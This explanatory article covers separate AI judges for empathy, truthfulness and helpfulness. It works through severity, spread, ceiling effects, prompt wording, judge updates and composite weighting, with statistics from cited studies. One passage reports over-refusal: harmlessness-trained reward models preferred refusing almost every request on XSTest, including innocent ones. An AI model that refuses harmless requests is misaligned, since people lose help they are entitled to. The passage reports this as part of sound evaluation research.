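# Using Separate AI Judges for Empathy, Truthfulness and Helpfulness, and the Calibration Problems That Follow

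## What is a pipeline with a separate judge for each value?

Developers cannot have people grade every reply their chatbots produce, so they give much of the grading to other AI models, called judges. A judge receives a user's message, the chatbot's reply and a rubric (a written set of criteria and scale points), and returns a score or a verdict. In a pipeline with a separate judge for each value, one judge scores only empathy, another only truthfulness and another only helpfulness. The developer then reads the scores side by side or merges them into one number.

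Such pipelines are ordinary commercial products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an evaluation service in which one model writes replies and another scores them, using a different prompt for each quality the customer selects. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* lists judges ranging from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so two customers can run the same test with very different judges.

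### One reply, three judges

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother has flu and that he feels sick with guilt because he failed to get her the antibiotics he believes would have killed the virus. Antibiotics do not act on viruses, so his guilt is based on a factual error. The chatbot replies that it is heartbreaking to be unable to get a parent the medicine she needed, and that he should be gentle with himself and try the pharmacy again tomorrow.

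The empathy judge could use the rubric in *Empathic Prompting* (2025), which divides a ten-point scale into bands. Dismissive replies that ignore the user's feelings fall in the lowest band, and shallow or directive replies fall in the next. Replies that lack one of three required elements, such as an open-ended question, score between 6 and 8. The chatbot's reply named the feeling but asked no question, so it gets a 7.

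For truthfulness, the developer might copy the set-up in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where the judge, GPT-4o, played a teacher grading a quiz. It received the question, the chatbot's answer, a known correct answer and a known incorrect one, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". If the known correct answer states that antibiotics do not act on flu viruses, the judge marks the chatbot's answer "incorrect".

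The helpfulness judge follows the rubric in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of judge prompts for that model. It gives each reply one overall rating, on a seven-point scale, for how well it meets the explicit and implicit expectations in the request. In a version for chatbots that look up documents, AWS labels the ratings from "not helpful at all" to "above and beyond". The chatbot offered a next step, but it was useless, so the judge picks "somewhat unhelpful", the third-lowest label.

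| Judge | Material it receives | Scale | Illustrative verdict | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Message, reply, rubric | 1 to 10 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Truthfulness | Message, reply, correct and incorrect answers | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect | 0 |
| Helpfulness | Message, reply, rubric | Seven labels | Somewhat unhelpful | 0.33 |

How the three scores are used depends on the pipeline's purpose. A report lists them separately, so the developer can see that a chatbot is warm but endorses mistakes. A pipeline with a pass mark uses the scores to make a decision. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems for family caregivers, scores most of its dimensions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single automatic-fail condition overrides every numerical score. Under a similar rule, the false claim about antibiotics could make the reply fail, however kind it was.

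The scores can also be used as a training reward. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four replies to each prompt, scored each for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and averaged the four scores. Training then increased the likelihood of replies that scored above the average for their group. The reply about antibiotics would get a plain average of 0.33, and a cold but correct reply could get the same.

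### Kinds of judge and forms of verdict

All three judges in the example are prompted language models, meaning general-purpose chat models whose criteria are written in a prompt. A developer can adapt such a judge to a new value in an afternoon by writing a new rubric.

A trained reward model takes more work. Its makers start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives the standard objective:

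loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two replies get the same score, the loss is 0.69, and if the better one leads by 3 points, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The resulting scores separate clear cases much better than close ones. Meta's safety reward model gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in 94% of the pairs where they had found it significantly better, and in 55% where they had found it negligibly better or were unsure.

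A classifier sorts replies into fixed categories, such as safe and unsafe, after training on labelled examples. Li and colleagues used a similar model, a small network called RoBERTa with four outputs, each between 0 and 1. On examples held back from training, its predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the human labels. Developers sometimes replace one kind of judge with another but keep the name of the measure. BeaverTails, a 2023 safety test, scored harmlessness with a trained classifier. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) instead gave GPT-4o a list of the test's 14 harm categories and had it flag replies, so the two "safe response" rates come from different kinds of judge.

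Any of these judges can score one reply on its own, and many can also choose between two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls these formats pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. A pass mark requires a score, because the better of two bad replies still wins a comparison. But comparison can be more accurate. In a simulated landing task, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that two judge models, Flash and Flash-Lite, ordered descriptions more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. Flash's scores clustered near the two ends of the scale, so about half of the pairs tied, versus 2.7% when it compared the same material directly. The task has little to do with conversation, but clustered scores produce ties on any subject.

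### Why developers split the values

The alternative to separate judges is a single overall score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a judge prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and requires one integer from 0 to 100. Under that prompt, a reply can lose 30 points for an error or for poor organisation, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

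Using a separate judge for each value became common practice in 2023. In July of that year, Meta described two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, explaining that the two aims sometimes trade off and that a single model struggles to serve both. Each model predicted human choices better than the other on its own value, by 63.2% to 56.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs and by 64.5% to 62.8% on the safety pairs. In October, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to prompted judges. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 replies from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each with its own rubric, and averaged the ratings to train a reward model. That model agreed with human preferences slightly more often than one trained on GPT-4's overall ratings, 71.0% against 69.9% across four datasets. They acknowledge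 that part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 seeing four replies together when it rated the separate aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall ratings.

Different values also need different evidence. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics, from goals that depend on human judgement, such as helpfulness. A truthfulness judge can often work from a reference answer. There is no single correct way to console someone, so an empathy judge has only its rubric. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of training methods, adds a reason to judge values separately during training: when several values share one reward, the model tends to improve on whichever is easiest to raise and may get worse on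 the others.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova tested what happens inside a judge that has to assess two values. They trained 54 small reward models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on a public dataset of human preferences with a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. A third of the models were trained on only the helpfulness part, a third on only the harmlessness part, and a third on both. The table gives average accuracy on some of their tests.

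| Test (accuracy in %) | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is right | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, refusal is right | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, answering is right | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval (easy), general instructions | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| MT-Bench (easy), conversation | 79.2 | 36.3 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 39.8 | 35.1 | 40.1 |

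Joint training hurt refusals most. On dangerous requests, the mixed models scored more than 50 points below the harmlessness specialists. On several helpfulness tests, they did only slightly worse or slightly better than the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to neurons that both goals relied on. Switching off those neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons tied to only one goal lowered it by about a point or less.

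XSTest mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that only sound dangerous, and the harmlessness models did so well on the dangerous ones because they preferred refusal almost everywhere. A simple average of the two XSTest rows gives the mixed models 75% and each kind of specialist just over 50%. Splitting therefore helps only if a later step decides which judge should count for which request. The result is only suggestive for empathy and truthfulness, because the models are far smaller than current judges and the values tested were helpfulness and harmlessness. It also concerns training, whereas a judge prompted with three rubrics has not been jointly trained on them, so any interference it shows must arise in some other way.

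A medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar shows a conflict between helpfulness and something closer to truthfulness. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) found that the underlying model, Gemma 4 E4B, answered about a third of questions on a set of Kenyan clinical cases by telling the nurse to see a doctor. A new system prompt cut that share to 3% and doubled the proportion of key facts in the answers, from 14% to 28%. Ren then gave the model the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions and looked for claims that went beyond them. The new prompt raised the number of answers with unsupported claims from 28 to 55. That is still under 2% of answers, and a claim that three short passages don't support may still be true. But a helpfulness judge that isn't given the passages would detect the improvement and miss the increase in unsupported claims.

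With only a single score, Ren could have chosen the wrong model. Under the same new prompt, Gemma 3n scored higher than Gemma 4 on a general medical rubric (0.110 against 0.038), but the judge flagged 11 of its 312 answers as dangerous, compared with one for Gemma 4. In one of the 11, Gemma 3n confidently recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, for whom the drug is unsafe.

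### One model with three rubrics, or three models

"Separate judges" can mean one model with several rubrics or several different models. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 with four rubrics, while Ren used different models. A model that suits one value may be a poor judge of another. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to grade answers against physicians' rubrics because its approval rate came closest to the physicians'. But it failed at judging unsupported claims, since it counted refusals and omissions as fabrications. Ren used a specialised detector, Lynx-70B, for that task instead, and GPT-5, which had been far too strict as a rubric grader, sorted the answers that Lynx had flagged.

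If one model applies all three rubrics, any general bias it has affects every score. If it favours long replies, a long reply gets three high scores, and the developer may mistake them for three independent confirmations. An update to the model also changes all three scores at once. Three different models share fewer biases, but they differ in severity (how low they tend to score) and spread (how widely their scores vary), and they change at different times. With either arrangement, developers need to check the scores for each value against human ratings, because even a single model can be lenient on empathy and harsh on truthfulness.

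Whether a judge scores criteria together or one at a time also matters. The judge in *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, scores up to 19 qualities of a conversation in a single pass. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time in its main runs to limit halo, which is when a general impression influences every score. A single model can keep criteria apart, at least on some tasks. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges scored summaries on four criteria and distinguished the criteria about as sharply as human experts did, while crowd workers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four.

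### Reliability, validity and agreement

A human expert might score four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 for empathy on a five-point scale, while a judge scores the same replies 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Reliability is consistency, either between raters or between repeated runs of one rater. If the judge returns the same scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, on every run, its repeat reliability is perfect. Reliability depends on the rubric as well as the model. On one dataset of rated replies, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability values of 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity and 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence.

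Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. If the four replies also grow longer from first to last, the judge might be scoring length, and a reader couldn't tell from the eight numbers.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example, the correlation is 1 even though the judge and the expert never give the same score.

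The one-point gap does lower weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. Larger differences count more, commonly because they are squared. The judge is always one point off, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the expert's scores with each of the judge's gives an average squared difference of 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

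The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It has several versions. One counts the judge's constant harshness as error and gives 0.77 here, while another ignores constant offsets and gives 1, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which version was used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve judges of student essays, breaks down the variation in their scores. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% of it, and differences in the judges' severity for 17%. Another 14% came from particular judges' reactions to particular essays, which can't be removed by shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount.

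Correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. On Ren's data, a judge that always answers "criterion met" agrees with the physicians' consensus 85% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Llama-4 Maverick reached 89% agreement but identified only 45% of the criteria that physicians had marked as unmet. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same problem between pairs of judges, with high raw agreement but chance-corrected coefficients near or below zero. Raw agreement and kappa are closer when verdicts are more evenly divided. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, for example, the GPT-4o truthfulness judge agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 replies, for a kappa of 0.81.

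### Three meanings of calibration

Calibrating a judge usually means adjusting it until its scores match human ratings on the same scale. Shen and colleagues do this with a few human ratings, so that the judge's score approximates the rating an average person would give. In the example of the four replies, adding one point to each of the judge's scores would calibrate it. Ren used a looser test, which compared overall approval rates. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was within 4 percentage points of that, and the rate for GPT-5 was almost 19 points lower. A judge can match the overall rate and still approve the wrong replies, so Ren also checked met and unmet criteria separately.

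Forecasters use "calibration" differently. They call a source well calibrated if the things it calls 80% certain turn out true 80% of the time. Cui and colleagues use this sense in their honesty rubric, under which GPT-4 checks whether the doubt expressed in a reply matches the reply's accuracy. That rubric concerns the chatbot's calibration, but a judge that reports how sure it is can also be calibrated in this sense. Such a judge's stated confidence may match exactly how often it is right, even while it scores a full point below every human.

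A developer who compares or adds scores from different judges also needs equal scores to mean equal quality. Matching each judge to human raters does not guarantee this, because expert raters may be stricter about truth than about warmth, and judges that match them perfectly will reproduce that difference. The developer first has to define when an empathy score and a truthfulness score are equal. The definition could be based on having the same rank among a fixed set of replies, or on how much of one value users would give up for more of the other. These two definitions can lead to different conversions between the scales.

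## Why do judges' scores not share a scale?

### Different kinds of number

A score of 0.7 might be a rescaled rating, the share of replies that passed a test, the share of comparisons a chatbot won, or a probability. These quantities differ even when one judge produces them from the same conversations.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 17 chatbots each handle 500 simulated customer-service requests and gave the transcripts to five judges. The judges rated several qualities from 1 to 5, and a program turned the ratings into a pass or a fail. Among other conditions, a conversation needed at least a 4 both for following the prescribed workflow and for guardrails (rules on privacy, identity checks and refusals). GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 average ratings of 3.25 for workflow and 4.57 for guardrails, and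 33.8% of the conversations passed. On a scale from 0 to 1, those figures become 0.56, 0.89 and 0.34.

No formula converts an average rating into a pass rate, because the pass rate depends on how many conversations reach the passing score. A chatbot that gets a 3 every time has the same average as one that gets a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half. If the passing score is 4, the first chatbot has a pass rate of 0% and the second has a pass rate of 50%.

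Win rates also depend on the opponent. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play characters more convincingly and checked the result on two outside tests. Before training, the model averaged 3.66 out of 5 on one test and won 0% of its comparisons on the other. Afterwards, it averaged 4.09 and won 37.1%. GPT-4.1 averaged 4.28 and won 34.3%, so it had a higher rating than the trained model but a lower win rate. The two tests used different tasks, so the scoring format explains only part of the discrepancy. Still, a model that narrowly loses every comparison gets the same 0% as one that loses badly.

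A trained reward model adds another difficulty because its scores have no upper or lower limit. One way to fit them between 0 and 1 is to set the worst reply in a batch to 0 and the best to 1. Rewards of −2, 1 and 4 then become 0, 0.5 and 1. If someone adds a fourth reply with a reward of 10, the reply with a reward of 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither that reply nor the judge has changed.

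Probabilities already run from 0 to 1, but they may cluster near those two ends. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked judges whether a reply was good and used the probability of a "yes" as the reply's score. Most scores were close to 0 or 1. A 0.95 from such a judge may mean only that the reply was acceptable, whereas a rating on a ten-point scale would have to fall between 9 and 10 to convert to 0.95.

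### Severity

Judges that use the same rubric and scale can still differ in severity. The most detailed evidence comes from scoring student essays, which is similar to scoring a quality such as empathy because the judge has to turn a written rubric into a number without a correct answer to check against. The gaps in severity may well be larger or smaller for empathy.

For *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 essays, at least three times each. The essays included 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, which the judges marked on five criteria worth a total of 1,000 points. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Within each language, all the judges received the same rubric. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 12, became unavailable before the English scoring began.

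On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points on the same essays. The other ten judges averaged 23 to 148 points below the reference. The human scores came from online marking services that did not record who gave them, so the reference is an uncertain baseline, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on it.

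The English essays allow a better comparison with people, because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of the 11 remaining judges spanned 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the essay set. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

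These differences matter when someone sets a pass mark. On one set of English essays with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, between 11% and 86% of all essays passed with a human rater but failed with the AI judge, depending on which judge was used, and the median was 66%. When a second human rater replaced the judge, the share was 4%.

### Why correlation misses severity

Despite the 219-point gap, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores on the Brazilian essays, between .47 and .56. The formula shows why this is possible:

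r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the judge's score for an essay, y is the human score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If a judge takes 200 points off every essay, its average also falls by 200, so every x − x̄ stays the same and so does r. Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge in the study, scored 189 points below the human reference but had a slightly higher correlation (.53) than Llama 3.3 70B (.50), which was only 30 points away. A developer choosing between the two by correlation would have picked Sonnet 4.6.

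Weighted kappa is affected by a judge's severity, but it doesn't show whether the judge is harsh or lenient, or by how much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a weighted kappa of .36, although Opus scored the essays about 70 points lower.

Repeated scoring doesn't reveal a judge's severity either. For nine of the 12 judges, a single score was dependable by a common standard (a coefficient of at least .80), meaning the judge would rank the essays in much the same way on another run. Averaging more runs from a harsh judge gives a more stable score that is still too low.

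### Spread

Two judges can have the same average and still use the scale differently. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly identical average ratings for workflow, 2.35 and 2.33, but the standard deviations were 1.09 and 1.44. A 4 was therefore about 1.5 standard deviations above GPT-5.5's average but only about 1.2 above Gemini's. All 17 chatbots had higher pass rates with Gemini as the judge. Its wider spread probably contributed by lifting more conversations to the required 4, although Gemini was also more lenient on guardrails.

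A narrow spread can make a judge lenient towards weak work and harsh towards strong work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Some essays land in the top fifth because a human marker happened to be generous, and a second marker would tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli removed the artefact on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held clearly on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. Where it holds, adding a constant to a judge's scores will correct the scores of average essays but leave those of the best essays too low and those of the worst too high.

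In *PersonaArena*, six judges scored four chatbots' role-playing on a five-point scale, and the spreads differed greatly.

| Judge | Score for Phi-4 | Score for Mistral Small 3.2 | Score for Qwen3-32B | Score for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| Phi-4 | 3.96 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 3.96 |
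| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.92 | 3.88 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored all four chatbots between 4.46 and 4.50, while GPT-4o scored them between 3.29 and 4.17. A score of 4.2 would therefore be higher than any GPT-4o gave and lower than any DeepSeek-R1 gave. Both judges are now old, but newer ones can differ in the same way.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that score levels differ between judges but describe the order of the chatbots as "quite stable". That is true of three of them, since no judge put Phi-4 above Mistral Small, or Mistral Small above Qwen3-32B, though there were several ties. The exception is GPT-4.1, which came first with two judges, second with two, and last or joint last with the other two.

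The table is too small to show whether rankings hold across judges. Each figure comes from only three role-plays per chatbot, scored on eight qualities. If DeepSeek-R1 gave whole-number scores, the gap between 4.50 and 4.46 is one point on one of 24 ratings. GPT-4.1's last place with that judge could easily be chance, but so could much of the apparent stability. The customer-service study, with 500 conversations per chatbot, is better evidence that rankings can stay the same when judges differ in severity. All five judges there ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4 mini second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third, even though GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 to 58.6% with Gemma 4 31B.

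### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when so many scores sit near the top of the scale that good replies and very good ones look alike. Girrbach and colleagues tested 12 open judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with one reply GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. The judges saw one reply at a time. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B and a specialised judge called Selene-1 gave even the rejected replies average scores between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most replies look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

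High scores led to many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred reply a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69% of pairs.

A finer scale reduces ties, but it doesn't necessarily add information. When the scale grew from five points to ten, Llama's ties fell to about 27%, and it ordered most of the newly separated pairs correctly. Its correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4. InternLM's ties fell by half, to about 34%, but its correct and wrong orderings each rose by 17 to 18 percentage points, so it broke those ties no better than chance.

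A rubric can also push scores toward the top of the scale. In the customer-service study, the judges had to give a 5 for guardrails whenever a conversation did not test any, and guardrails had the highest average of the five qualities with every judge. A developer could easily mistake a high guardrails average for proof of caution, when some of the 5s were given only because nothing risky came up. The same could happen with an empathy judge that gives full marks by default when a user expresses no feelings.

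Scores can also cluster near the bottom of the scale. The judges' pass rates for GPT-5.4 differed by almost 25 percentage points, but for the weakest chatbot, Qwen3-1.7B, they ranged only from 1.2% to 4.0%. A developer who compared the judges on that chatbot alone would have thought them equally strict.

### Severity that changes with the value

One correction per judge may not be enough, because a judge can be harsher about some things than others. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think this happens. The paper tested assistants that start useful work before the user asks for it, in a simulated environment called Proactivity-Gym. Two judges, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the same 2,070 runs with the same prompts.

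| Measure | Scale | Qwen average | Gemini average | Gemini minus Qwen | Average size of the difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well-grounded work | 0 to 1 | 0.427 | 0.597 | +0.170 | 0.170 | .92 |
| Complete, usable work | 0 to 1 | 0.179 | 0.345 | +0.166 | 0.166 | .89 |
| User's likely trust | 1 to 5 | 3.335 | 3.201 | −0.134 | 0.324 | .89 |

Gemini gave higher scores than Qwen for correctness and slightly lower scores for trust. If a developer noticed only the correctness gap and lowered all of Gemini's scores by 17% of the scale, the two judges' correctness scores would align, but the gap in their trust scores would widen from 0.13 to 0.81 points.

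In the table, the average difference for both measures of the work equals the average absolute difference, so Gemini must have scored at or above Qwen on practically every run. For trust, the differences averaged 0.32 points in size but mostly cancelled out, because Gemini scored higher on some runs and lower on others. Even a separate correction for trust would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

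Which judge is more lenient can change even within one value. The same judges assessed whether an assistant had handled competing tasks in the right order. Gemini credited the assistant with attending to the urgent task in 57.4% of runs, compared with 31.3% for Qwen. But Gemini credited it with explicitly postponing the less urgent task in only 8.5% of runs, compared with 13.1% for Qwen.

The judges in the customer-service study differed in a similar way. Of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the second-highest average for guardrails but the lowest for workflow, communication and efficiency. Gemma 4 31B gave the highest average on every criterion. Laskar and colleagues had no human scores for these conversations, so we can't tell which judge was most accurate. Even so, a judge may tend to score high or low overall and also have a separate tendency for each value.

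### The wording of prompts and scales

Developers can also change a judge's scores unintentionally by rewording its instructions. In the widest comparison so far, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, three prompt lengths and four scales into 120 judges. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. At least ten people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the judges' scores to that scale.

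On average, a judge's mean score was 0.11 points from the human mean, and 7% of the judges were off by more than 0.3 points. The average gap is about 2% of the seven-point range, whereas the judges in the essay audit were off by an average of 93 points, or 9% of their range. Single sentences are easier to judge than essays, which may explain much of the difference. The judges did worse on toxicity, about which people agreed less, than on sentiment, with average biases of 0.16 and 0.07 points. Empathy in a long reply probably has more in common with toxicity than with sentiment, so an empathy judge may not do as well as the overall average suggests. A judge with a small average bias can still make larger errors on single items, which averaged 0.61 points for toxicity.

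Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the problem came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as "neutral". A judge that did so would give a harmless sentence a 0, which is the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint of the human scale meant "moderately toxic". An empathy scale from −3 to 3 could cause the same confusion, because 0 might mean either no empathy or a moderate amount. Longer prompts with examples cut the average toxicity bias across all scales from 0.21 to 0.12.

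In a second task, the same ten models used reference answers to mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. They were accurate 96.5% of the time, although the answer key relied partly on the judges' own majority verdicts. Longer prompts made them stricter. Wrong answers that they had accepted made up 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Because mistakes were rare, the share of answers marked correct fell by only about two percentage points. A truthfulness judge that has a reference answer is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

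Each model also tended to err in the same direction on sentiment as on toxicity, whereas in Proactivity-Gym the direction changed with the value. One possible reason is that rating a sentence for sentiment and rating it for toxicity are similar tasks, while checking someone's work and estimating a user's trust are not. Judging empathy and judging truthfulness differ at least as much as those last two tasks.

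Rewording the rubric also affected the essay judges. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the order of the judges from most lenient to harshest changed considerably, though it stayed nearly the same with a paraphrased Portuguese rubric. Asking for one overall score on the Brazilian essays, instead of five separate ones, made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A judge's severity therefore depends on both the model and the rubric, so a developer who rewrites the rubric has to measure it again.

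### Updates to the judge

A judge's scale can also shift when the provider releases a new version of the model, even if the prompt stays the same. The essay audit included five pairs of older and newer judges, and severity changed in all five by more than chance could explain. In the table, severity is the average distance from the human reference, on the 1000-point scale.

| Update | Severity before | Severity after | Change | Correlation before and after |
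|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | .51, .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | .51, .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | .55, .56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | .47, .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | .50, .53 |

(Some changes differ by a point from the rounded figures beside them.)

Updates shifted scores in both directions. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. A developer who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a project would have seen scores fall by 133 points with no change in the writing, and could have blamed the writers. The correlation with human scores rose slightly, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Weighted kappa changed clearly in four of the five pairs, but a developer would still have needed human scores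 to learn the direction and size of the shift.

All 12 judges ran on Amazon's cloud platform, so some of the changes may come from how Amazon ran the models rather than from the models themselves. A developer who rents a judge over the internet sees the same effect either way. Developers can measure such a shift by rescoring old replies with the old version, but only while that version is available. Sunkavalli's account lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

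## What goes wrong when the scores are combined?

### Chosen weights and effective weights

When a developer weights three judges equally, the judges rarely have equal influence on the composite score, the single number made from all three. The judge whose scores vary most has the most influence.

The size of the effect follows from two facts about variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ. Multiplying a score by a weight w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of uncorrelated scores add up. A composite of three uncorrelated scores therefore has this variance:

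w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²

Each judge's effective weight is its own term divided by the total.

Suppose all three judges score from 0 to 1. The truthfulness judge gives only 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect" and passes 70% of replies, so its scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. The other two judges each give most replies similar scores.

| Judge | Standard deviation | Variance | Share with equal weights | Share with empathy's weight doubled |
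|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 4% | 15% |
| Truthfulness | 0.46 | 0.2116 | 87% | 77% |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 9% | 8% |

To give all three judges the same share, the developer would have to weight empathy 4.6 times as heavily as truthfulness. The 87% share for truthfulness results from its yes-or-no format rather than a deliberate choice, though some developers may be happy for truthfulness to dominate. If the chatbot improves until 95% of its replies are correct, the standard deviation for truthfulness falls to 0.22 and its share falls to 59%, even with the same weights.

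Correlation between judges also changes their shares of the composite's variance. Each pair of judges adds 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance, split equally between them, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Suppose warmer replies are wrong more often, so that empathy and truthfulness have a correlation of −0.3. With equal weights, empathy's own term is still 0.0100, but its half of the pair's term is −0.0138, which brings its share to −2%. The composite now tends to fall slightly as empathy rises, even though the developer gave empathy a third of the weight.

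When two scores are positively correlated, the composite counts what they have in common twice. If empathy and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.5, their joint share rises from 13% to 18%. The increase is reasonable if kind replies really are more useful, but not if both judges are reacting to the same general impression.

### A change of scale can reverse a ranking

Suppose system P averages 4 out of 5 for empathy and 0.70 for truthfulness, while system Q averages 3 out of 5 and 0.92. The developer wants both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and has two obvious ways to convert the empathy ratings.

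| Conversion of empathy rating x | P's empathy | P's composite | Q's empathy | Q's composite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 1)/4 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.710 | P |
| x/5 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.760 | Q |

One point of empathy is worth 0.25 under the first formula and 0.20 under the second. Q's lead of 0.22 on truthfulness falls between these values. The formulas also place the bottom of the scale differently, at 0 and at 0.2, but this doesn't affect the ranking because adding a constant to every system's score leaves the gaps unchanged.

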